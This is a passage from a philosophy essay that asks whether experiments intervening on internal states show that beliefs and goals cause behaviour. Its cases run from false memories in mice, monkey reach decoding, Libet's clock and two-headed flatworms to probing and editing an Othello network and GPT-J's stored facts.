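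## Experiments that alter internal states

If beliefs and desires guide a person's actions, changing one of them should change what the person does. Suppose a man who wants light is about to flip a switch, and a neuroscientist could remove his belief that the switch works the lamp while leaving everything else in his brain as it was. If that belief causes him to flip the switch, he should now leave it alone and do things that suit someone who wants light but lacks the belief, such as looking for a torch. A blow to the head would also stop him from flipping the switch, so a change in his behaviour is evidence that the belief guides his actions only if it is the change that the content of the belief would lead us to expect.

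The neuroscientist should also get the same result with people whose brains realise the belief differently. Otherwise, she may have found only that a particular pattern of firing moves a particular finger. Her results could show whether states we identify by their content have the effects we would predict from that content, but they could not refute epiphenomenalism.

### A false memory in mice

Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, came close to this experiment with mice. They used genetically modified mice and a virus that together make neurons sensitive to light if they are active at the right time. A drug in the mice's food prevents this, so the experimenters could choose when to label neurons by withdrawing the drug. The main experiment had three steps:

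1. Each mouse explored box A without the drug. This labelled the neurons that responded to box A in the dentate gyrus, part of a brain region called the hippocampus that is important for memory.
2. The next day, with the drug back in its food, the mouse received foot shocks in a different box, B. During the shocks, light from an optical fibre reactivated the neurons labelled in box A.
3. Over the next two days, the experimenters put the mouse in box A and in a new box, C. They measured how much it froze, as frightened mice do.

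The eight mice froze in box A much more than they had before the shocks, although they had never received a shock there. They did not freeze more than usual in box C. Six control mice that lacked the light-sensitive protein went through the same procedure and did not show the effect.

In a second experiment, 11 mice visited both A and C before the shocks, but the light reactivated only the neurons for A. They later froze in A and not in C. In another group, the experimenters labelled the neurons for C instead, and those mice froze in C and not in A. This is the best evidence that content matters here, because the two groups differed in which box the reactivated neurons had responded to. Other mice avoided one of two chambers after the experimenters reactivated the neurons for that chamber during shocks. Freezing and staying away are different movements, but both make sense for an animal that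 is afraid of a place.

The labelled neurons presumably differed from mouse to mouse, since the experimenters selected them by how each mouse's brain had responded to the box. The effect therefore doesn't seem to depend on one exact set of cells, but it does depend on where the cells are, because the same procedure failed in CA1, another part of the hippocampus. In CA1, about 30% of the active cells were the same for two different boxes, compared with about 1% in the dentate gyrus. Ramirez and colleagues suggest that CA1 may distinguish places more by when its cells fire than by which ones fire. If so, activating the right cells with light would not reproduce the memory.

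The intervention also had the side effect of making the mice freeze less in box B, where they had actually been shocked, than mice given the same shocks without the light. The experimenters had therefore weakened a true memory, or interfered with its formation, while creating a false one.

It isn't clear what the false memory was about. A person with a false memory might believe she was hurt in a certain room last Tuesday, but the mice may only have expected something bad in box A, or felt uneasy there. The experiment also poses a difficulty for Dretske's view that content explains behaviour through what a state indicated during learning. When these neurons became linked to fear, a light was making them fire while the mouse was in box B, so they did not then indicate that it was in box A. They were about box A because of what had happened the day before.

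### Reading a monkey's goal

Musallam and colleagues (2004), in *Cognitive Control Signals for Neural Prosthetics*, aimed to help paralysed people control machines by thinking about what they want to reach. They implanted electrodes in three monkeys, mainly in an area of the parietal cortex that is active when a monkey plans a reach. A target flashed on a screen for 0.3 seconds, and the monkey had to remember its position for a second or more before reaching. The experimenters first recorded which firing patterns preceded reaches to each target.

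They then stopped requiring the monkeys to reach. While a monkey waited, a computer used 0.9 seconds of its neural activity to work out which target it had in mind. If the computer was right, a cursor appeared at the target and the monkey got a reward. If the monkey moved its hand during the wait, the trial ended. In three sessions with one monkey, the results were:

| Neurons used | Possible targets | Correct | Expected by chance |
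|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (parietal) | 4 | 64.4% | 25% |
| 8 (parietal) | 6 | 63.6% | 16.7% |
| 16 (premotor) | 8 | 67.5% | 12.5% |

The small group of parietal neurons that carried information about where the monkey meant to reach also carried information about how much it valued the reward it expected. The neurons distinguished the targets more sharply when the monkey expected orange juice instead of water, or a larger or more likely reward. In a later analysis, the computer correctly identified about 85% of the time whether the monkey expected its preferred reward.

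In *Mental Causation and Neural Mechanisms*, Woodward (2008) uses this research to argue that the monkey's goal, rather than the exact firing pattern, causes its reach. If each of eight neurons could fire between zero and nine times during the 0.9 seconds, there would be $10^8$ possible combinations of spike counts, but the computer sorts them into only four goals. One extra spike would presumably not have changed where the monkey reached, so the goal is proportional to the reach, while the exact pattern is too specific.

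This illustrates well how a goal could be a difference-maker, but the experiment supports the claim only indirectly. Small differences in firing didn't affect the cursor because the experimenters had programmed the computer that way. They might still affect the monkey's muscles, although monkeys reach for the same target on many trials, which suggests that they don't. Musallam and colleagues also read the monkeys' goals without changing them directly. They could change a goal by flashing the target somewhere else, but the flash might have affected the reach through other neurons as well. A stronger test would be to change the activity during the wait from the pattern for one target to a pattern for another, and then see where the monkey reached.

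### Libet's clock

The best-known experiment on intentions seems to be evidence against the view that they cause actions. In 1983 Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked people to watch a spot move quickly round a clock face and to move a hand whenever they felt like it. Afterwards, the participants reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the *readiness potential*, a slow build-up of electrical activity that precedes voluntary movements. It began about half a second before the movement, but the participants' reports placed the urge only about a fifth of a second before it.

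The psychologist Daniel Wegner concluded that conscious will is an illusion. In his view, unconscious processes produce both the movement and the feeling of having willed it, and the feeling does not cause the movement. The man's conscious wish for light would then precede his movement without causing it, as a falling barometer precedes a storm.

The order of events doesn't show that the intention did nothing. When a row of dominoes falls, the first falls before the second, but the second still knocks over the third. Similarly, the activity behind the readiness potential could cause an intention, which could then cause the movement. To rule this out, Libet would have needed evidence that people would have moved without the intention.

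Libet also measured when people noticed an urge, which may not be when they began to intend to move. An intention is a state that guides behaviour, and someone could be in that state before noticing it. If the readiness potential were the start of an unconscious intention, Libet's experiment would show that intentions cause movements and that we become aware of our intentions only after they begin. His participants had also intended to move a hand at some point ever since they agreed to take part, and they would not have made the movements if they had refused.

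In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues questioned whether the readiness potential is a sign of any decision. In their model, a quantity $x$ in the brain drifts up and down, and the person moves when it crosses a threshold. In each short time $\Delta t$, it changes by

$$\Delta x = (I - kx)\,\Delta t + \text{noise},$$

where $I$ is a steady push towards moving, which comes from the instruction to move at some point, and $k$ is the rate at which $x$ leaks away. Suppose that $I$ is 0.1 and $k$ is 0.5. Without noise, $x$ would settle at $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$. If the threshold is 0.3, the person moves only when random fluctuations happen to carry $x$ the rest of the way.

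If researchers line up many movements and average the brain activity before them, they will find a slow rise because they have selected only moments when the activity went on to cross a threshold. The average sea level over the minute before each wave that wet a certain rock would also rise, even though no decision caused it.

Schurger and colleagues tested the model by sometimes interrupting people with a sound and asking them to press a button as fast as they could. If activity drifts all the time, the fastest responses should come when it already happens to be near the threshold. As *Free Will and Neuroscience* explains, a slow build-up did precede the fast responses, and it began well before the sound, which the participants could not have predicted. On this account, according to *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement*, the decision to move comes only about 150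 milliseconds before the movement, near when people report being aware of it.

In *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, Schurger (2018) made the noise in the model more like real brain activity, in which each fluctuation depends partly on earlier ones. *Probing for intentions* finds that the early readiness potential does not reflect awareness of preparing to move, but says that researchers still disagree about what process it reflects.

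Schurger's model gives the intention to take part a causal role. Without the instruction, $I$ would be lower and $x$ would rarely, if ever, reach the threshold. The intention explains why someone moves a hand during the experiment, while noise helps explain why she moves it at one moment and not a second later. Wegner could still be right that the conscious *feeling* of willing has no effect on the movement, but someone can hold that intentions are physical causes without claiming that people notice them in time.

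### Two-headed flatworms

Planarian flatworms can regrow a whole body from a small piece. In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients* (2017), Durant, Morokuma and colleagues cut the heads and tails off genetically identical worms and kept the middle pieces for a few days in octanol, a chemical that blocks the channels through which neighbouring cells pass electrical signals. About 25% of the pieces grew a head at each end, 72% grew into worms that looked normal, and the rest had no eyes and no clear shape.

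Octanol leaves the worms' bodies within a day, but its effect lasted. When the experimenters cut both heads off 100 two-headed worms and left the pieces in plain water, every piece grew two heads again. They also cut up treated worms that looked normal. Of 155 pieces, 23% grew two heads, although untreated pieces of that size always grow one. The treatment had therefore changed how these worms would regenerate without changing how they looked.

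Durant and colleagues found that the normal-looking worms had the usual genetic markers of heads and tails in the usual places, and that their dividing cells were distributed normally. But a voltage-sensitive dye showed that the surface cells of their tails were in an electrical state like that of a head, at least in the worms that later grew two heads.

The experimenters then tried to reverse the change. They cut up 102 two-headed worms and treated them with a drug that changes the voltage across cell membranes in the opposite direction. About a third grew back with one head and kept doing so through at least four more rounds of cutting. All 102 control worms grew two heads. The reversal matters because octanol might have affected the worms in other ways, and the second drug changes the voltage by a different route. The second drug still failed on about two-thirds of the worms, and Durant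 and colleagues accept that other mechanisms may also be involved.

Michael Levin, the senior researcher, describes the result as a change of target. In a news release quoted in The Scientist, he says that "regenerative target morphology can be edited to diverge from the current anatomy". *Counting with Cilia* explains his wider theory that a growing body works like a thermostat, reducing the difference between its present shape and a shape stored in electrical signals. According to *Looking for keys in model organisms*, his laboratory treats developing bodies as "cognitive agents", and on this view the octanol gave the worms a new goal.

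A critic can object that the voltage might only be a switch. A ball pushed over a ridge rolls into a different hollow and stays there, but nothing in the ball represents the new hollow. Similarly, a certain voltage at a wound might make a head start growing without anything in the worm representing a two-headed body. For Levin's comparison with a thermostat to hold, some part of the worm must register its present shape, and changing that part's signal alone must alter what grows. The voltage experiments do not identify such a part.

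The normal-looking worms are a further problem for Levin's reading. If they had acquired the goal of having two heads, most of them should have grown two heads after the next cut, but only about a quarter did. Durant and colleagues explain this with a model in which an electrical memory normally keeps regeneration on course and the treatment breaks it down. If that is right, these worms have lost a firm target rather than acquired a new one. The two-headed worms are a better example of an edited goal, since they reliably rebuild the new shape, but it isn't clear whether the goal would belong to the worm or to the cells that rebuild it.

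### Editing a neural network

Neuroscientists can record from only a small part of a brain, but the engineers of an artificial neural network can read and change every number in it. They can also restart the network in exactly the same state, change one thing and compare the results, which no one can do with a mouse. This makes it much easier to change one state alone, if they can find the right one.

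In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play Othello, a board game with black and white pieces. They then trained *probes*, separate programs for reading information from a network's internal activity. The probes could detect, for example, whether there was a black piece on square e4. This correlation did not show that the network used the information, so the researchers changed the activity from the pattern for a black piece on e4 to the pattern for a white one. The network then made moves that suited a white piece there, although the record of the game had not changed, much as the mice feared a box in which they had received no shocks.

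Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses this experiment and a similar one on facts. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues studied GPT-J, a language model, which is a network that continues a piece of text by predicting the next word. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", it answers "Paris". They proceeded roughly as follows:

1. They scrambled the activity that came from the words "The Eiffel Tower", so that the model no longer answered "Paris".
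2. They put back the original activity in one place at a time, to see where this restored the answer. A middle layer of the network turned out to be especially important.
3. They adjusted the connections in that layer until the model answered "Rome".

The edited model also gave related answers that the researchers had not trained it to give, such as advising people who wanted to see the Eiffel Tower to fly to Rome. We would expect this if a single state guided many answers, as a person's belief does, whereas no state of Block's look-up machine does so.

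But when given "Rome has a tower called", the edited model did not produce "The Eiffel Tower". Someone who had come to believe that the tower was in Rome could also name the tower when asked about Rome. The method also seems to depend on particular words. The model processes "cheese" and the French "fromage" quite separately, so the researchers may have changed what follows certain words without changing a belief about the things those words stand for.

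Meng's team changed a network's connections, which stay the same from one conversation to the next, whereas Li's team changed a network's activity during a particular game. Chalmers compares this to the difference between a belief someone has even while asleep and a judgement she is making now. The Othello experiment is better evidence of a judgement-like state than the Eiffel Tower experiment is of a lasting belief, because the edited pattern represented a position on the board and changed the network's moves to match.

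### When an edited state counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for calling a state of a language model a belief. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: where we would expect the model to know the answer, what we read from the state is mostly true.
- *Coherence*: the state gives consistent results for related sentences, such as a sentence and its negation, or two ways of saying the same thing.
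- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading the state works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- *Use*: the model uses the state in working out what to say.

High accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe detects truth. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that distinguished true sentences from false ones with over 80% accuracy. Their sentences included affirmative statements such as "Penguins can fly" but not negated ones such as "Penguins cannot fly". When Herrmann and Levinstein tested similar probes on common facts with negations added, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, roughly chance. The probes had apparently detected something other than truth that correlated with it in the original sentences.

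Coherence alone is also too weak a criterion. "Most Westerners believe this" might be nearly as consistent across sentences as "this is true", so a coherent state could represent either. Even all four criteria may not distinguish truth from what most people accept, if the two coincide in every sentence we can check. Researchers would have to find cases where the truth differs from what most people accept and see which one the model's answers follow.

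Accuracy resembles Davidson's principle of charity. Herrmann and Levinstein add that we should be able to interpret and measure the state, because they want the criteria to be useful to people who study these models. That condition is reasonable for choosing what to measure, but as an account of belief it oddly excludes a state that guides a model's answers exactly as beliefs do if nobody can read it. A naturalist who wants to know what causes behaviour can drop it. Uniformity may also be too strict, since a person's brain might store knowledge of faces and knowledge of arithmetic quite differently.

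Chalmers groups theories of content by two ideas. One is that a state represents what it carries information about, usually its causes. The other is that what a state represents depends on how the system uses it. He thinks neither is likely to be enough. The information account works well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as democracy, and the way a system uses a state often fits several interpretations.

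The guessing counter shows why experimenters need evidence of both what normally produces a state and what the state causes. We could interpret the counter as wanting to be right or, with a different belief about its sensor, as wanting to be wrong. Suppose an engineer adds ten heads to its stored count. Both interpretations predict that it will then guess heads, so the intervention doesn't help us choose between them. If we also require its states to represent what normally produces them, we have a reason to prefer the interpretation that it wants to be right. The Othello experiment provided both kinds of evidence. The probes found activity that went with black and white pieces in the games, and the edit showed that the network used this activity.

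Goals are harder to find than beliefs, because the same content can belong to either. A player may believe that there is a white piece on e4, want one there, or suppose that there is one while thinking about a move. As Chalmers points out, the Meng team's method does not apply to goals as it stands, though researchers might extend it with sentences such as "My goal is that…". An edit that made a model complete this sentence differently might change only the model's output, not its goal. A better test would be to change the internal state, block the system's usual way of getting the new result, and check whether it finds another way.

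If a network passed this test, Jonas could still say that the goal belonged to the engineer who put it there. But where a goal came from can't by itself determine whose it is. Ramirez and colleagues chose which box their mice would fear, and the mice that stayed away from a chamber were still protecting themselves. Jonas would have to argue that the mouse differs because it has a body it needs to protect, and none of the experiments on networks gives a network such a body.
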